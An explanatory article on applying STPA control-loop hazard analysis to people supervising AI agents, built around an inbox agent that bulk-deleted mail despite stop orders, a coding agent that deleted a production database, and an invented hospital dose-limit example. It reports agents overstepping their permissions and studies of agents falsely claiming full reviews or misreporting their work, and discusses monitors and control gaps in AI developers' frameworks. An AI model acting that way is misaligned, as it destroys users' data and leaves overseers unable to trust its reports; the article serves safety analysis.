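# Hazard Analysis of Human-AI Collaboration: Modelling Control Loops and Feedback between People and AI Agents

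## What a control-loop hazard analysis is

A control-loop hazard analysis looks for ways a system could cause harm through how its parts direct and inform one another. The analyst draws a diagram of who gives commands to whom, what information comes back and what each party believes, then looks for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances. The best-known method of this kind is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Engineers have used it on aircraft and cars, and researchers have begun to apply it to people who work with AI agents. These are AI systems that work towards a given goal over several steps, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools.

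A small accident from February 2026 shows the kind of problem such an analysis is meant to find. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent to go through her email. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model execute commands on the user's own computer. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). This had worked well on a small test inbox, but on her real one the agent began deleting mail in bulk. She sent three orders to stop from her phone between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., but the agent carried on, so she ran to the computer to halt it there. She later called it a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety*.

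Yue's own diagnosis is that the large inbox had triggered compaction. A language model can take in only so much text at once, its context window, and when a conversation nears that limit OpenClaw replaces the older turns with a summary. Her instruction to wait was in the older turns, and the summary lost it. OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the program's documentation as of November 2026, describes the feature as on by default and one of its fallbacks as "deliberately lossy". That text postdates the incident, so the details may have differed in February. If Yue is right, though, nothing broke. The summariser shortened a long conversation, the model worked from the text it had, and the mail service obeyed valid commands. Yue meanwhile believed that the agent would ask first. (Why her messages did not halt it is a separate question, about stopping and not about belief.)

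### The loop

Engineers describe an arrangement like this as a control loop, and the inbox contains two of them, one on top of the other.

| Part of the loop | Meaning | Yue and the agent | The agent and the mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | A person, program or organisation that decides on actions to keep something within limits | Yue | The agent |
| Control action | A command or intervention the controller can give | Set the task, approve a suggestion, order a stop | Search, archive, delete |
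| Controlled process | Whatever the controller acts on | The agent | The mailbox |
| Feedback | Information that returns to the controller about what it controls | The agent's messages on her phone | Search results and command output |
| Process model | What the controller believes about the thing it controls | The agent will wait for approval | Old mail to clear, and after compaction no rule about waiting |
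| Decision rule | How the controller gets from those beliefs to an action | Leave the agent alone until it proposes something | Carry on with the task as the remaining text describes it |

The decision rules in the last row are guesses based on what each party did. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) calls such rules the control algorithm, and notes that a person's process model is usually called a mental model.

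The agent is in both loops because Yue controls it and it controls the mailbox. Aircraft automation is in a similar position, between the crew and the flight surfaces. The two process models therefore have to agree, and here compaction changed the agent's model without correcting Yue's. OpenClaw's interface now displays a divider when it has compacted a conversation, with the amount of text saved, but Yue would have needed to know which instruction was gone to correct her belief.

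### Accidents as inadequate control

Control-loop hazard analysis is based on Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) traces the model to a phone call in her first week as a computer science lecturer, from a Hughes Aircraft engineer who was struggling with what he called "software safety" on a torpedo project. By about 2000 she had become discouraged because engineers were diligently performing safety analyses that seemed to have little effect on accidents, and the techniques had hardly changed while digital components had spread into almost every system. In response, she drew on the systems engineering that followed the Second World War, the System Safety movement among American aerospace engineers in the 1950s, and the work of Jens Rasmussen in Europe.

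The argument starts from the claim that safety is an emergent property, which arises from how the parts of a system interact. Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with air traffic. Each airline could choose a sensible timetable, but if they all chose to land in Chicago at five o'clock, the result would be chaos. Inspecting any single airline would not reveal the problem. Air traffic control prevents it by imposing a constraint on all the airlines together, that aircraft keep a minimum distance apart. If safety depends on such constraints, an accident means that something failed to enforce one. Thomas (2020), in the teaching primer *System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, summarises the model by saying that losses are caused by inadequate control.

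Control here includes interlocks, maintenance procedures, regulation and workplace culture, and a broken component is one of the ways to lose it. In the inbox case, the constraint was that the agent should not delete mail without Yue's approval. This existed as one sentence in a conversation, while the agent had full power to delete. An analyst using STAMP would therefore ask what was preventing the agent from deleting mail, and how that safeguard stopped working.

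A reasonable objection is that "control" is defined so broadly here that it covers everything, so attributing an accident to inadequate control predicts nothing. Leveson and Thomas themselves describe STAMP as a set of assumptions about how accidents occur, not as a method of analysis. Its value depends on whether the search it prompts finds dangers that other searches miss.

### What the failure-based methods ask

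The older methods take a system apart, study the pieces and combine the results. According to Leveson and Thomas, this works when the pieces operate independently, behave the same alone as together, are not part of feedback loops, and interact in ways an analyst can examine two at a time. Those conditions hold well enough for much electromechanical equipment. At least the feedback condition fails when a person supervises an agent, because what the person does next depends on what the agent last reported, and vice versa.

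In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst goes through the parts list and works out how each part could fail and what would follow. For the inbox, this would produce entries such as "mail service unreachable" or "summariser returns nothing", none of which happened. A good analyst might also list "summary omits an instruction", but summaries omit things by design. This omission was dangerous only because the missing sentence had been stopping the agent from issuing the delete command. A parts list doesn't show that, because it doesn't describe the relation between Yue and the agent.

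A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it, joined by ANDs and ORs, often with a probability on each. It is poorly suited to events in which nothing at the bottom of the tree has failed. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's landing legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded, which was expected behaviour, but nobody had put it into the software requirements. The software met those requirements, but it took the signals for touchdown and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

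Human error probabilities estimate how often a person will skip a prescribed step or get it wrong. Thomas's account of Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777 that struck a sea wall on approach to San Francisco in 2013, shows what these estimates leave out, though he warns that it simplifies a complicated accident. The pilot flying had disconnected the autopilot and moved the thrust levers to idle, and the autothrottle, which manages engine power, went into a hold mode in which it would not add thrust. It would leave that mode if both pilots also switched off their flight directors (the displays that guide steering). The pilot flying called for this and the other pilot answered "okay", but one switch stayed on. As the aircraft sank below its glide path, the pilot flying pulled the nose up, believing that the autothrottle would "wake up", but the engines stayed at idle. A reliability analyst could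 assign a probability to the switch being left on, but that number would leave out the fact that the pilot flying had no indication of the other pilot's switch, and so could not find out that the belief was false.

Leveson and Thomas also make a more basic objection, that failure probabilities presuppose random events and neither software nor people fail at random. Language models complicate this a little, because their output varies from run to run and anyone can measure an error rate. But that rate applies only to the conditions of the test. Yue had in effect run a test on the small inbox, and she could infer very little from the result about the large one.

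Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, faced the same choice of methods when they analysed an AI coding agent inside a generic AI company. They set aside fault trees, FMEA and several related methods, partly because tree methods assume an identifiable triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. They also set aside numerical risk modelling, because there are no recorded catastrophic cases to base estimates on. The older methods can still be useful for the parts they suit. Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, go further and claim that in every comparison so far it has found everything the older methods found, and more.

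### STPA in outline

The method has four steps.

1. The analyst and the stakeholders agree on the losses, the outcomes they will not accept, and on the hazards, the system states that lead to a loss under unfavourable conditions.
2. The analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, their control actions, the feedback they receive and the processes they control.
3. For every control action the analyst looks for unsafe control actions: contexts in which giving the action, withholding it, mistiming it or wrongly prolonging or cutting it short leads to a hazard.
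4. The analyst then writes loss scenarios, accounts of the causes that could produce an unsafe control action or leave a safe one without effect.

A hazard differs from a loss in that the system's engineers can control it. At a nuclear plant, whether a radioactive release kills anyone depends partly on the wind, but the engineers control the release itself, so the release is the hazard. For Yue, the loss would be mail she wanted to keep, and the hazard is that mail leaves the inbox without her approval, even if all of it is junk. Reversing the hazard gives a safety constraint, a condition the system must meet to prevent the hazard. Here the constraint is that mail must not leave the inbox without the owner's approval. One unsafe control action is then that the agent deletes a message when Yue has not approved its deletion, and in one loss scenario compaction leads it to do so. The three unheeded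 orders to stop belong to the other half of step four, which covers safe actions that have no effect.

### When one of the controllers is an AI agent

These steps do not require human controllers or simple software. But *STAMP/STPA* analyses of AI encounter properties that an autothrottle lacks.

An AI agent plans each step anew from the text available to it, so analysts cannot inspect its decision rule as they can the 777 autothrottle's. The autothrottle leaves its hold mode under five written conditions, which a pilot can learn and an analyst can copy out. An agent may also choose an action that nobody had in mind when setting the task.

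It also acts through tools, which determine what it can do. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* describes an incident at PocketOS, a company that supplies software to rental firms. A coding agent working in a staging environment, a copy used for testing, hit a credentials problem and tried to fix it unprompted. It used an access token that was intended for one limited function but carried broad permissions. A single call, with no confirmation step, deleted the live database and the backups, which were stored on the same volume. An analyst has to list an agent's control actions from its permissions, because a list based on this agent's task description would have missed the deletion.

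*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) identifies wrong timing and wrong duration as the unsafe control actions that may be hardest to overcome, because people and AI systems can work at very different speeds.

The property with the most evidence is that an agent reports on its own work. An airspeed indicator measures the aircraft's speed independently of the autothrottle, but much of a person's feedback about an agent is prose written by the agent, the same controller the person is trying to check. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe an agent that was repairing a database. It added code to create the missing tables and said the tables would now exist in time. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new routine discarded any instruction that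 began with a comment, and all of them did. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of a sample of 435 work reports from real programming sessions.

In a controlled test, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models sets of files to review and checked the agents' reports against the logs. In 67.9% of runs the agent left at least one file unopened, although a single line from a file was enough to count it as opened. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs the final response either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures described by users, counts 679 cases (10.3%) in which an agent misrepresented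 what it had done. That percentage is a share of complaints and does not measure how often agents do this in ordinary use. The two measured rates come from programming and file review, so an email assistant might do better or worse. For a hazard analysis, it is enough to know that an agent's feedback to a person can be false while every component is running normally.

### Who does it, when, and what comes out

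Stakeholders, who may be managers, regulators, customers or users, decide which losses the analysis considers. The rest of the work needs someone who knows the method and people who know the system, which for an agent includes those who will supervise it day to day. Outsiders can do a version of the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues built their control structure from what AI companies and regulators had published, and turned gaps in the public record into requests for disclosure. They say that other analysts with the same sources would probably have drawn a different structure and found different hazards. The analysis still depends on such judgements, but the method lets others check them. An AI tool used for the analysis is another controller to examine. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to such a tool and found hazards such as a report being emailed while validation errors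 were unresolved.

Leveson and Thomas recommend starting the analysis before the design exists. Analysts can begin with one controller, one control action and one controlled process, then add detail as the designers make decisions. For an agent, that means starting before anyone has decided which tools and permissions it gets. The analysis also works on a finished system, but there it mostly finds gaps, which cost more to close at that stage.

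The analysis produces a set of safety constraints and loss scenarios, from which the team derives design requirements, operating procedures, training, test cases and audits. Each item refers back to the unsafe control action, hazard and loss behind it, so someone who later wants to remove an approval step can look up what it was for. The analysis does not produce probabilities, so a team that wants to know how often its agent will delete the wrong message has to measure that separately.

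## Drawing who controls what, and who learns what from whom

In an invented hospital, doctors order medicines through prescribing software. The software blocks any order above the maximum dose for that drug and type of patient, which it looks up in a dose-limit table. The hospital's medicines committee revises its dosing guidance every few weeks, and an AI agent has the job of updating the table to match. An on-call engineer assigns the agent's tasks and approves its changes. Both the agent and the engineer can apply a change to the table or undo the last one, whoever made it. A duty pharmacist can freeze ordering across the hospital if the limits look wrong.

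### Losses, hazards and constraints

To find the losses, Leveson and Thomas suggest listing the stakeholders, asking what each of them values, and turning each value into a loss. Patients value their health and the hospital values being able to treat them, which gives two losses:

- L-1: A patient dies or suffers an injury.
- L-2: The hospital cannot treat its patients.

"The agent enters a wrong limit" does not belong on this list, because it names a component and a cause before anyone has looked for where the trouble could come from. The team should also write down what it is leaving out. Here that is the theft of patient records, which another hospital might well include.

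Next, the team draws the system boundary around the parts that the designers have some control over: the agent, its permissions, the approval procedure, the software and the freeze. How tired a doctor is at four in the morning and whether a nurse notices an odd dose before giving it lie outside the boundary, because the designers cannot change them. The committee's guidance also comes from outside. The team assumes that it is correct and should record that assumption, because an error in the guidance would pass through every control described below.

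The obvious hazard is "the dose-limit table is wrong", but it has two faults by Leveson and Thomas's criteria. It refers to one component, which would draw attention away from other routes to the same danger, and "wrong" is about as vague as "unsafe", a word they tell analysts to keep out of hazards. These are better:

- H-1: Doctors can order a dose above the approved maximum. [L-1]
- H-2: Doctors cannot order a dose that the guidance permits. [L-1, L-2]

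The brackets link each hazard to its losses. H-1 could lead to a loss if a decimal point is misplaced and nobody on the ward spots it. H-2 could lead to one if a patient has sepsis and needs an antibiotic within the hour. This list has only two hazards, and Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten.

H-2 covers both a limit that is too low and the pharmacist's freeze. The hospital's emergency measure therefore removes one hazard by creating the other, and the team can see this before drawing anything.

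The matching safety constraints are that doctors must not be able to order a dose above the approved maximum and must be able to order any dose the guidance permits. Further constraints apply if a hazard arises anyway. If the software accepts doses above the maximum, staff must detect this and stop the affected orders before patients receive them. Carlucci and colleagues add constraints for recovery after a loss, which here would mean finding and treating everyone who received too much. None of these constraints specifies a solution. If the team wrote "the engineer must approve every change" at this point, it would rule out other arrangements that might work better.

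For a large system, the team can also break hazards down by asking what somebody must control to prevent them. Leveson and Thomas list deceleration, acceleration and steering for an aircraft that comes too close to objects on the ground. For H-1, the list would be the content of each limit, when it takes effect, and the check on each order. Somebody or something has to control each of these, and the control structure shows who or what does.

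### The control structure

In the diagram, height stands for authority. Each controller sits above the things it controls, with arrows pointing down for control actions and up for feedback. Sideways arrows show other information, such as messages between colleagues. The engineer goes at the top, with the agent below and the prescribing software below that. A second arrow runs from the engineer to the software because the engineer can also change the table directly, as pilots can bypass the automation and brake by hand. The pharmacist also has an arrow to the software.

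The arrows describe function, so the engineer's approval is the same arrow whether the engineer sends a chat message or presses a button. An arrow means only that a route exists or that the designers intend to build one. The later steps cover whether the agent obeys the command and whether the feedback is true.

Leveson and Thomas derive the feedback each controller needs from its responsibilities. In their example, an aircraft's brake control unit has to pulse the brakes during a skid, so it needs wheel speeds to detect the skid. The hospital's engineer has to let through only changes that match the guidance, which requires a correct belief about what each change contains. The engineer therefore needs to see both the change and the guidance.

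Fleming and Leveson (2015), in *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts*, divide a process model into the current state of the process, its desired state and the ways it can change. For the engineer, these are the limits in force, the limits the guidance requires and everything that could change the table. An engineer could easily be right about both sets of limits but forget that the agent can undo changes as well as apply them.

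The table below gives the hospital's control structure. "Own account" marks feedback the agent writes about its own work, and "independent" marks feedback from any other source.

| Controller | Action | Decision authority | Feedback | Belief needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Assign a task to the agent | Sets the goal | Independent: committee notices. Own account: agent's report on finished work | Which limits are out of date |
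| Engineer | Approve a proposed change | Approve | Own account: agent's description of the change. Independent: guidance | The change matches the guidance and alters nothing else |
| Engineer | Apply a change | Carry out | Independent: change log | The change is correct and nobody has applied it yet |
| Engineer | Undo the last change | Reverse | Independent: change log | The last change is the faulty one |
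| Agent | Draft a change | Propose | Independent: guidance, and the table as it stood when the task began | What the table holds and what the guidance requires |
| Agent | Apply a change | Carry out | Independent: software's confirmation | The engineer has approved exactly this change |
| Agent | Undo the last change | Reverse | Independent: software's confirmation | The last change is the faulty one |
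| Duty pharmacist | Freeze ordering | Halt | Independent: alerts about blocked orders, calls from wards | A limit is wrong, and waiting is more dangerous than freezing |
| Prescribing software | Block an order | Veto | Independent: the order and the patient's record | The table matches the guidance |

The software has a row because it makes decisions, even if very simple ones. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) counts people, teams, computer programs and language-model agents as possible controllers. The dose-limit table is the software's process model, its only information about which doses are acceptable. The software's row therefore shows that the agent's job is to edit another controller's process model. If the agent enters a wrong limit, the software will still enforce it reliably.

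*Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar arrangement, in which automation proposes a plan for a group of drones and one operator approves or denies it. Its diagram gives the operator separate mental models of the fleet controller, the drones, and the environment and mission, while the fleet controller needs only models of the drones and of the environment and mission. An operator who delegates the detailed work therefore has to understand the fleet controller too, just as the engineer needs a model of the agent as well as of the table. In the diagram, both the proposed plan and the fleet's status reach the operator through the fleet controller, so the operator has no way to check the automation independently. The diagram is deliberately abstract, and a real system might have other channels.

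### Splitting up decision authority

Control includes at least six rights: to propose an action, approve it, carry it out, veto it, halt an activity in progress, and reverse a result. Different parties may hold these rights, so it is not enough to say that the engineer is "in control" of the table.

*Agentao* (Jin, 2026) describes software that enforces the separation between proposing an action and carrying it out. The model's output counts as a proposal, and the host program decides whether to execute it. Jin claims no formal safety guarantee for this. The hospital has no such separation. The engineer approves changes in a chat, but the software accepts any change from the agent's account, approved or not. An analyst should record both what the agent is permitted to do (make approved changes) and what it is able to do (make any change), because a similar gap let a coding agent delete PocketOS's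 database.

Arrangements like this may be common. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of automations built on the n8n platform, found that designers mostly connect a model's output to actions without an explicit human step. This finding comes from workflow files, which show where the output goes and where people can intervene, but cannot prove whether the model makes independent decisions under real inputs. Configuration files are therefore useful for filling in the action column of a table like the hospital's, but they are a poor source for the beliefs.

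If nobody answers, a change that needs approval does not go ahead, but one that is only subject to a veto does. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* recommends that an approval design also cover timeouts and missing responses, which the hospital's does not. If the agent treats an hour without a reply as consent, the engineer has only a veto, even if the procedure calls for approval. The table also shows that nobody has a veto over changes to the limits. The pharmacist, who is probably the best judge of a dose, has no part in the decision until the change is in force.

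Halting and reversing also have different effects. A freeze stops new orders but leaves the wrong limit in the table. Undoing the change corrects the table, but by then the software has already accepted some orders, and some patients may have had the dose. The analyst therefore has to specify exactly what the controller can halt or reverse. For example, the pharmacist can halt ordering, but that does not halt the agent.

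Such a breakdown has uses besides adding approvals. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Kang and Hong, 2026) proposes running STPA on an agent's workflow and turning the results into enforceable rules about where data may flow and in what order the agent may use its tools. The aim is to depend less on users' confirmation and to make the agent's autonomy a deliberate design choice. In the hospital, one rule might be that the software refuses a change unless it holds an approval for that same change. The agent would then be unable to make a change it isn't allowed to make. The rule would guarantee that the engineer had pressed "approve", but not that the engineer had read the change.

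The table's feedback column doesn't show how the agent learns that it has approval, because approval comes from above. *Use of STPA for Analyzing Information Flows in Distributed Autonomous Systems* (McDermott and Folds, 2024) gives a controller separate inputs for intent, rules and authority. In its example, a chief executive tells his human resources director to hire someone within two months and to bring him the top three candidates. The instruction orders a hire but reserves the final choice for the chief executive. The paper presents a conceptual model and does not test whether it improves an analysis, but the distinction is useful for agents. The hospital's agent may receive its task, the guidance and the engineer's approval as text in one conversation. Each should still have its own arrow, because one can disappear while the others remain, as apparently happened when the agent in Summer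 Yue's inbox kept its task but lost the instruction to wait.

### The agent's own account and independent readings

The hospital could hardly do without the agent's reports, but they can be false, so an analyst needs to know where a person is relying on a report alone.

Here, a reading is independent of the agent if the agent does not write it, cannot alter it, and does not choose which parts a person sees. The hospital's change log is independent because the prescribing software writes it. If the agent summarises the log for the engineer, the engineer is again relying on the agent's own account, even if every line of the log is accurate. Using a second AI system to write the summary helps only partly. Carlucci and colleagues list a separate hazard in which critical monitoring data reaches people only after automated components have filtered it.

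By this test, the engineer's approval rests on weak evidence. The guidance is independent, but it shows only what the table should contain. The engineer also needs to know what the agent is about to write, and the only source for that is the agent's description. The change log would show the actual change, but only after it has taken effect. Even showing the engineer the actual change next to the agent's explanation might not be enough, since Carlucci and colleagues argue that a reviewer who reads both together tends to confirm the stated intent. They inferred this from the structure of code review and did not observe reviewers.

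A reading can also stop being independent when somebody changes a permission. The public documents that Carlucci and colleagues drew on describe internal coding agents that can inspect the code of their own safeguards and could technically try to modify them. If the hospital's agent had administrator rights over the prescribing software, it might be able to edit the log. The analyst would then have to draw an arrow from the agent to the log and move the log to the other category.

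Feedback can be independent of the agent and still miss a hazard, as the pharmacist's row shows. All of the pharmacist's feedback comes from sources other than the agent. But alerts go off when a limit is too low and blocks orders, not when it is too high. They therefore reveal H-2 but not H-1, the hazard the freeze is meant to address.

### An agent in two roles, and how much to draw

The agent is a controller in three rows of the table and is controlled in two of the engineer's rows. It should still be one box in the diagram, because two boxes would hide how what it believes about the engineer's instructions determines what it does to the table.

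The direction of some arrows may seem doubtful. The agent's request for approval is feedback and points upwards, even though the engineer responds to it. Leveson and Thomas say that triggering a response is not enough to count as control. A pilot who declares an emergency can expect air traffic control to react, but has no authority over it. Control involves purposeful decisions towards a goal and usually some supervision of whoever is lower down. Mislabelling an arrow would probably do little damage. If analysts label a command as feedback, they will miss it when they look for unsafe commands, but they should find the same problem later when they look for missing or late feedback.

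It is harder to decide how many boxes to draw. Leveson and Thomas begin with a single "flight crew" and leave the individual pilots for later. The hospital's table does the same with its engineer, a role that several people fill on a rota. One box is enough as long as the people it represents know the same things. At a shift change, the outgoing engineer may have approved something the incoming one has never seen, so an analyst studying handovers has to split the box.

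The agent could also be drawn as several boxes. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* treats the language model, the validators, a voting mechanism and the gate that exports reports as separate controllers within one tool. A single box would hide anything that goes wrong between them. It would make sense to separate the hospital agent's model from the program that runs it if, for instance, that program shortened long conversations.

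The number of controllers in a model also depends on the purpose of the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues drew the same generic AI company with fifteen controllers when they studied its governance and with three when they applied STPA to its coding agent. They kept the models coarse because breaking monitoring, code review and access control into their parts would have made the diagram too dense to explore.

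### Missing arrows

Some flaws are visible as soon as the diagram exists. A controller may lack the feedback it needs to choose an action, or feedback may go to someone who cannot do anything with it. Two controllers may be able to give the same component conflicting commands without noticing. The hospital's table has several gaps of this sort beyond those in the approval procedure:

- Nobody has an action that halts the agent. The engineer can withhold approval, but the agent does not technically need it.
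- Nobody has an action that lifts the freeze. Until somebody does, H-2 continues.
- Nobody tells the pharmacist that a limit has changed.
- The agent and the engineer can both undo the last change, and neither gets a notice when the other has done so. Two acceptable actions could therefore be dangerous in combination.

To find such gaps, McDermott and Folds ask the same few questions about each function. They ask what information the operator needs and where it comes from, what actions result and who receives them, and what else could influence the action. For the pharmacist's freeze, the gap is that the pharmacist has no source of information about the table.

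It is better to leave the cell empty and attach a question for someone who would know than to fill it with a guess, such as that the software supplier can lift a freeze or that a ward manager knows whom to call. The guess may be right, but nobody will check it once it is written down. The answer to the question may be that the arrow exists and the analyst missed it, in which case the diagram needs correcting, or that the hospital has to create it. Johnson and colleagues ended up with 64 questions and 65 recommendations. In one of their scenarios, the missing arrow is an alert to the drone operator when a plan that could have waited becomes urgent.

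### What AI developers' published frameworks leave out

A team inside the hospital can ask the pharmacist, but outsiders who want to know how AI companies control their own agents have mostly documents to work from. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is a variant of the method for working from documents. It starts from a concept of operations, which describes in ordinary language how people will run a system that does not exist yet. Fleming (2015) developed STECA in the MIT thesis *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* because traditional hazard analysis works best late in development.

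Fleming and Leveson cite an estimate from the defence sector that 70 to 80 per cent of the decisions affecting safety are made in the early concept stages. The usual early analyses identify causes such as "human error", which are too general to guide a design. Analysts using Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) instead search the concept document for control loops, identifying who is supposed to command what and what they are supposed to know. Fleming and Leveson applied STECA to a plan for American air traffic in which aircraft would follow computed paths through space and time. Such plans tend to rest on many unstated assumptions, and finding the missing parts of a loop helps to expose them.

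AI developers do not publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for a generic developer. They compiled it from the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and from system cards, risk reports, and laws in force in California and the European Union. They found fifteen controllers in these sources: five AI monitors and reviewers, four technical mechanisms such as sandboxes, and six human roles. The analysis lists 21 control relationships between these controllers and what they act on. Each has a controller, an action, a process and a feedback channel, much like the rows of the hospital's table.

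The authors marked each element as explicit in the sources, implied by them or absent, and left the absent ones blank. They made an exception for practices so standard that their omission from the sources would not suggest they were absent. With this method, they found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies.

The sources are fairly detailed on monitoring, access control and code review, where most findings concern whether the controls are fast or extensive enough. They are much thinner on who decides policy. Six of the 21 relationships show this best:

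| Action | Named controller | Feedback in the sources |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain the policy on what a deployed model may access | None | None |
| Assess catastrophic risk from internal use and write quarterly summaries | None | None |
| Make scaling decisions, including on the scope of deployment | Executive-level safety officer | None |
| Authorise temporary internal deployment before the full audit is complete | Executive-level safety officer | None |
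| Pause, restrict or reroute a model after confidence in it drops | None | None |
| Report safety incidents to the regulator | None | The incident itself |

Four of these actions have no named owner. There is a similar gap in who controls the mechanisms that enforce policy. For example, the sources describe a filter that blocks any agent command that isn't on a permitted list, but not who writes the list. Carlucci and colleagues point out that code reviewers judge one change at a time, so if the list grows a little every week, nobody is responsible for noticing how permissive it has become.

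They also report that the safety officer can widen deployment by letting a model into internal use before its audit is finished, but that no one is named who can narrow it. However, their table includes restricting the scope of deployment among the same officer's scaling decisions. The remaining gap is smaller, but would matter most in an emergency: no one is named who can pull back a model already in use when confidence in it falls. The missing feedback may be just as serious, because the officer is the named decision-maker for both scaling and early deployment, and the sources do not specify what information the officer receives for either.

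These findings concern the public record and don't show that AI companies lack these controls. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that internal owners may exist without being public. The record also combines several companies, so a control that appears in it may be missing at any one of them. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to help parse the text and check the sources, with manual review, so they could have overlooked a sentence that names an owner and recorded that owner as missing.

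The findings matter most where the law already imposes a duty. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and to produce the quarterly summaries, so outsiders could reasonably expect to verify who does this work. For the other blanks, a developer could respond by naming the owner or explaining why the arrangement works without one.

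## Finding unsafe actions and unsafe combinations of actions

The hospital's control structure contains nine actions, none of which is dangerous in itself. Leveson and Thomas point out that engineers would not build in an action that was unsafe in all circumstances. In the third step of STPA, the analyst therefore looks for the circumstances that make each action unsafe.

### One controller at a time

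A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

- The controller withholds it, and a hazard follows.
- The controller gives it, and a hazard follows.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops it too soon or keeps it going too long.

Leveson and Thomas call these categories provably complete. This is plausible, because a controller either gives an action or doesn't, and an action it gives can only be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its length. But the claim covers only the categories, so an analyst can go through all four and still not think of a circumstance that makes an action unsafe.

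Analysts write each unsafe control action as a sentence with five parts: the controller, the type (given, withheld, mistimed or wrong length), the action, the context and the hazard. An example is "The engineer approves a change when the change sets a limit above the approved maximum [H-1]". Beginners get the context wrong. Some replace it with the outcome, as in "the engineer approves a change, resulting in an overdose", which omits the conditions that make approving unsafe. Others write in a belief, as in "when the engineer wrongly thinks the change is correct". The context should describe the actual conditions, because giving only a belief hides other possible causes, such as the engineer approving the change without reading it or meaning to approve a different one.

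The table below applies the four types to the engineer's approval and to the agent's next step, applying the change.

| Type | Engineer: approve a change | Agent: apply a change |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | E-1: The engineer does not approve a change when the limit in force contradicts the guidance and the change would correct it. [H-1, H-2] | A-1: The agent does not apply a change when the limit in force contradicts the guidance and the change would correct it. [H-1, H-2] |
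| Given | E-2: The engineer approves a change when the change contradicts the guidance. [H-1, H-2] E-3: The engineer approves a change when it corrects one limit but spoils another. [H-1, H-2] | A-2: The agent applies a change when the change contradicts the guidance. [H-1, H-2] A-3: The agent applies a change when the new limit belongs to a different drug or type of patient. [H-1, H-2] |
| Mistimed | E-4: The engineer approves a change too late, when the committee has since revised the guidance again. [H-1, H-2] | A-4: The agent applies a change too early, when the guidance behind it is not yet in force. [H-1, H-2] A-5: The agent applies two changes in the wrong order when both concern the same limit. [H-1, H-2] |
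| Wrong length | Not applicable if approval is a single command | A-6: The agent stops applying a change too soon, when it has updated only some of the limits that the guidance revised. [H-1, H-2] |

Every entry leads to both hazards because a limit can be too high (H-1) or too low (H-2). For any action that includes a number, Leveson and Thomas recommend checking whether the number could be too large, too small or in the wrong direction.

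The agent's column has no entry for applying a change without approval because, under the hazards the hospital has chosen, a change is harmful if it contradicts the guidance, whether or not anyone approved it. If the hospital objects to unapproved changes as such, perhaps because a named person has to answer for every limit, its list of hazards is incomplete. It could add "a limit is in force that nobody has approved". Leveson and Thomas suggest revising the hazards in this way when an analyst finds an important unsafe action that doesn't lead to any of them.

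Approval is no reason to leave out A-2 either, even though the engineer should catch a wrong change before it reaches the table. STPA is a worst-case method, so analysts list an unsafe action even if a safeguard would normally stop it. The safeguard may fail, and nobody would want the agent to apply wrong changes even if the safeguard worked.

Johnson and colleagues filled in a similar table for the operator who approves plans for a group of drones. The operator can withhold approval from a plan that meets the mission's objectives, approve one that doesn't, or approve a good plan so late that it has become a bad one. The researchers marked the last type of unsafe action, which concerns duration, as not applicable because approving is a discrete command. In the hospital, whether that type applies depends on the design. If the agent can still act on an approval sent by chat a week later, the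 approval has a duration and can last too long. The analyst could instead record this as the agent applying a change too late, as long as it appears somewhere in the analysis. Similarly, A-6 is possible only if the software writes a long change one limit at a time. If it writes the whole change at once, the analyst can delete the entry.

Reversing an entry gives a constraint on one controller. For example, E-2 becomes the constraint that the engineer must not approve a change that contradicts the guidance.

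### Where single rows fall short

This procedure works less well for "undo the last change", which both the engineer and the agent can do. Suppose the last change set a limit too high. The analyst writes that the engineer does not undo the last change when it is faulty [H-1], and then writes the same about the agent. Reversing these entries gives one constraint that the engineer must undo a faulty last change and another that the agent must do so. If both comply at about the same time, the software undoes two changes, and the earlier one may have been correct.

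A careful analyst could avoid this within ordinary STPA. The context of an unsafe action may include previous actions and the states of other controllers, so the analyst can write "the agent undoes the last change when the engineer has just undone the faulty one". But nothing in the procedure prompts the analyst to do so. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023) make the same criticism in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, even though Leveson developed STPA. They call the method powerful but say that analysts need more guidance to deal with collaboration systematically.

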